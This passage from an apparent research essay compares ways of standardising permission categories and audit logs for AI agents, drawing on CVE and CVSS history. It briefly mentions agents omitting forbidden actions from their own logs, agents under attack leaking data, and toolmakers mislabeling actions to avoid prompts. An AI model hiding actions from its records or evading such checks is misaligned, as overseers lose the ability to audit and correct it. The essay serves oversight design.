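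Zhao and colleagues prove that an auditor who reads only the agent's records can never confirm such a claim. The agent could have sent a forbidden email and left it out of the records, which would then look the same as if it had never sent one. Signing the log doesn't help, because a signature protects only the entries that exist. In an experiment that Zhao and colleagues cite, researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in an agent's log. A check for tampering within the log caught none of them, while a separate log kept outside the agent's software caught all 28.

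Existing formats supply parts of this record. According to *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI*, the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex can record the action along with the reviewer's verdict, risk and authorisation ratings, and reasoning. The format has no separate fields for who can undo an action or who receives data, so an auditor would have to look for those facts in the command or the free-text reasoning. OpenAI marks the format as unstable, and one of the two channels for exporting logs keeps them for only 30 days.

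A draft internet standard on agents' identities, which Zhao and colleagues examined, has a different gap. Its minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient. Another draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, would tie each authorisation to the exact request and separately record what the agent's software sent.

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proposes a log vocabulary with four basic verbs: read, write, share and invoke. Optional fields record whether data stayed inside the company, what kind of resource was involved, how sensitive it was and whom it concerned. Each entry also identifies the job the user delegated. Without that identifier, if an agent reads files and posts messages for two jobs at once, the log may not show which job led to which message.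 The four verbs are too coarse for deciding on permissions, since a force-push and a corrected typo would both be "write". Companies can, however, add verbs such as "delete".

According to *Faramesh* (2026), the pressure for a common format arises only when decision records cross a boundary, for instance when a company hands them to an outside auditor. A company that uses one vendor and does its own checks can manage with that vendor's log.

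### Shared names and shared scores in software security

Software security has tried sharing both names and severity scores, with different results. In 1999, two researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that supports the US government, were trying to combine the output of several security tools. Their paper, *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999), describes a flaw in a file-sharing system that one database called "nfs-guess" and another called "NFS file handle guessing check". A third source covered it in a bulletin along with other flaws. The researchers couldn't count the known flaws in that system, because one tool had 13 tests for them and two databases returned 20 and 4 results.

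Mann and Christey proposed a public list that would give each flaw one name and do nothing else. They called it a "Common Vulnerability Enumeration", or CVE, which now stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures.

Each tool could keep its own description of a flaw and link it to the shared name. Researchers had no agreed way to classify flaws, and Mann and Christey argued against waiting for one. They pointed out that chemists had a list of 33 elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev published the periodic table. By 2006, more than 230 products and services had joined a programme for checking that they used the names properly, according to *Happy Birthday, CVE!*, a post on Adam Shostack's blog.

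The parallel with agents is imperfect because a CVE name refers to a flaw that someone has found, while a permission scheme has to describe actions nobody has taken yet. A list for agents would therefore name types of action, and its designers would have to choose how specific to be. "Delete" is too broad, because it covers both moving something to the trash and deleting it permanently, but a separate name for every command would be too narrow. Mann and Christey faced a similar choice and settled on the level of detail that most existing tools used.

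Severity scores have been harder to share. Users of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) answer eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker needs a victim's help, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people with an average of 6.5 years of CVSS experience to score common types of flaw.

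| Question | Flaw | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Can the damage spread beyond the faulty component's own security boundary? | Each of five flaws | About 60% no, 40% yes |
| Does a victim have to do something? | Harmful code stored on a web page | 58% yes |
| Does a victim have to do something? | Harmful code in a link | 76% yes |
| Does the attack come over a network or locally? | Flaw in a PDF reader | About 60% local, 40% network |
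| Does the attack come over a network or locally? | Flaw in a web browser | About 70% network, 30% local |

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave at least one a different severity rating. Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experts had called difficult, so these results probably overstate how inconsistent CVSS is in general. But in an earlier study they cite, 384 people scored flaws that were mostly picked at random, and 38% of their severity ratings differed from those in the US government's database.

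These results complicate the case for sharing facts, because people answered the table's questions differently even though those questions called for descriptions. For example, they disagreed about the stored code because some counted visiting the page as doing something and others didn't. The same could happen with a question such as "Is the effect external?", which makers of agent tools already interpret differently. "Can anyone outside the company read it?" leaves less room for interpretation.

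Where people find the definitions also matters. Participants who consulted the official CVSS documents while scoring did better, but only about a quarter did so. An online calculator was used by 77%. Years of experience made no difference. Designers of an agent vocabulary should therefore put the definitions and examples in the form that toolmakers fill in.

Most participants considered CVSS useful despite its problems, partly because it gives people a common way to discuss severity. A rough shared score can help a team decide which reports to read first, but it is a weaker basis for letting an agent act unattended.

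### Objections to a standard

The facts about an action depend on its context. "Close tab", for example, has no single correct label for reversibility. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, then closed and reopened the tab. Chromium and Firefox restored a draft in a plain text box, but Safari didn't. None of the three restored a draft in a box with formatting controls.

Designers can deal with much of this by describing each call in the environment where it runs and treating unknown answers as unsafe. Waghmare and Sufi's program, for example, puts any tool it doesn't recognise in the strictest class. But the context has to be a required part of the record. CVSS has optional scores for local conditions, and only 55% of the participants in Wunder and colleagues' study used them at work.

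Context includes what the agent did earlier. Once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's rule treats any action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. In recordings of agents under attack, the rule would have stopped all 29 harmful actions they could identify, while a simpler rule that asked for approval before changes would have stopped 18. Across 1,209 harmless recordings, their rule would have added only nine prompts to the simpler rule's 1,895. The whole improvement came from treating web page requests as possible leaks, which requires recording who receives data even when an agent is only reading.

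Another objection is that toolmakers can supply false information about their tools, and a shared vocabulary might give them more reason to. If labeling an action "recoverable" reduces prompts everywhere, a toolmaker who wants a smoother product will be tempted to use the label even when it is wrong. One participant in Wunder and colleagues' CVSS study similarly admitted choosing an answer arbitrarily to force a low score.

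Testing can catch some false entries, as it did with the Git commit, but only if the test is independent of the label. Waghmare and Sufi's program passed all 738 checks of whether it applied its own rules correctly, but those checks couldn't reveal that the Git entry was incomplete. Some facts can come from a more reliable source than the toolmaker, such as the code server for whether a branch is shared, or the mail gateway for who received a message. The remaining facts, like the protocol's proposed labels, should only be able to make a response stricter.

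Critics could also argue that agents are changing too quickly to choose categories now. Gekker and colleagues favour clearer terms but warn that standardising too soon can suppress useful differences in thinking. They recommend separating disagreements that better definitions would resolve from those that reflect different goals, and documenting the latter. CVSS shows how a poor category can last. Its designers added the question about damage spreading beyond a component in version 3.0, after researchers suggested a similar one, and users of version 3.1 still disagreed about it.

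This is a strong objection to a standard set of risk levels or responses, but a weaker one to a short list of facts, because a fact that turns out to be useless can be ignored and a new one can be added without changing the old records. Each record would need to include its vocabulary version, as CVSS scores do.

The last objection is that companies might fill in the fields and stop thinking. In Pochampally's study, a simple rule based on risky words matched the students' majority answers on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of ten AI models did. But when Pochampally changed one important feature of a scenario, such as whether the user could undo the action, the rule's decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs. A vendor could use a rule like that to pass a test of agreement with people's answers while ignoring what makes an action dangerous.

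CVSS is also misused. FIRST, which maintains it, says that the score measures severity and shouldn't be used to measure risk, yet 56% of participants used it in their risk assessments. Shared facts don't prevent this kind of misuse, but they do allow a better test, in which an auditor changes one fact in a record, such as whether a saved copy exists, and checks whether the scheme's decision changes when it should.

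### Mapping schemes to each other

Vendors could also keep their own categories and publish how they correspond to other people's. Galdon Clavell and colleagues do this for AI risks. They publish their taxonomy in a machine-readable form with a permanent identifier for each concept, so that others can link to it. For agents, a mapping would have to state whether two categories match exactly or one is broader. Here is how it might look for a message to someone outside the company:

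| Scheme | Nearest category | How it compares |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's guide for screen-using agents | Sending, posting or submitting something | Broader, because it also covers forms and public posts |
| Singapore's framework | Irreversible actions | Broader, because it also covers payments and permanent deletion |
| The Model Context Protocol's labels | Open-world | Broader, because it also covers web search |
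| Claude Code's block rules | Exfiltration | Narrower, because it leaves out messages with no private data |

A mapping between two schemes doesn't require anyone to change a product or agree on what is dangerous, and an outsider can write one from published rules. But mappings take a lot of upkeep. Ten schemes form 45 pairs, and a change to one scheme can affect nine of them. Mann and Christey wanted a common list partly to avoid this work. If each scheme is mapped to a shared list of facts instead, ten schemes need only ten mappings.

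A mapping also can't supply information that a scheme never recorded. Waghmare and Sufi translated the Model Context Protocol's labels into their five classes for 481 tools, and the translation differed from their own classification for 118. One of their classes covers actions that someone can make up for at a limited cost, for example with a refund. No combination of the protocol's labels expresses this class, so the translation was wrong by their standard for all 13 tools in it.

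If a scheme required approval for that class and above, the translation would have removed the prompt for 20 tools and added one for 41. These figures don't show which classification is right. Waghmare and Sufi call theirs a draft, and when Sufi reviewed 148 entries, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions in batches, only 75 of the resulting ratings matched the draft. Even so, a mapping good enough to compare two reports may not be good enough to decide whether an agent needs permission.

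### What auditors, officials and companies each need

Auditors need a log format more than they need common categories. To check a company's claim about its agent, they need the exact request, the version of the rules that applied, the approval, and a second record that the agent can't alter. Shared risk levels would add little, because an auditor can test whether a company followed its own rules without agreeing with them. To compare two vendors, the auditor would also need the same facts about the same actions and a count of the actions that each scheme never examined.

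Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, starting in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Zhao and colleagues point out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, so the required logs may not be the right kind.

Officials who collect incident reports mostly need shared facts and a shared unit of counting. NIST had this use in mind when it looked for a common way to describe agents' tools. If a report form asked the five questions about each action, an official could find the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police by searching for actions that sent something to an outsider and that nobody could take back. To judge severity, officials would do better to ask about consequences, such as injuries or financial losses, than to collect vendors' ratings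 of "high" and "medium".

Lawmakers may still want to require a particular response in a few cases, especially where the harm would fall on someone who isn't the user and would never see the permission prompt. They would have to decide whom to protect, and a shared vocabulary can only help them write that decision precisely.

A company that oversees agents from several vendors has the most demanding needs, because it wants to apply one set of rules before each action runs. It needs the facts in machine-readable form, and they must be accurate because an error could let a harmful action through. Existing standards let one system pass structured permissions to another, but according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), they depend on a shared vocabulary that no standard supplies.

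Such a company could start with the few facts its own systems can confirm, such as who receives an email or whether a branch is shared. It could set its own thresholds on those facts and leave each vendor's checks in place for everything else.
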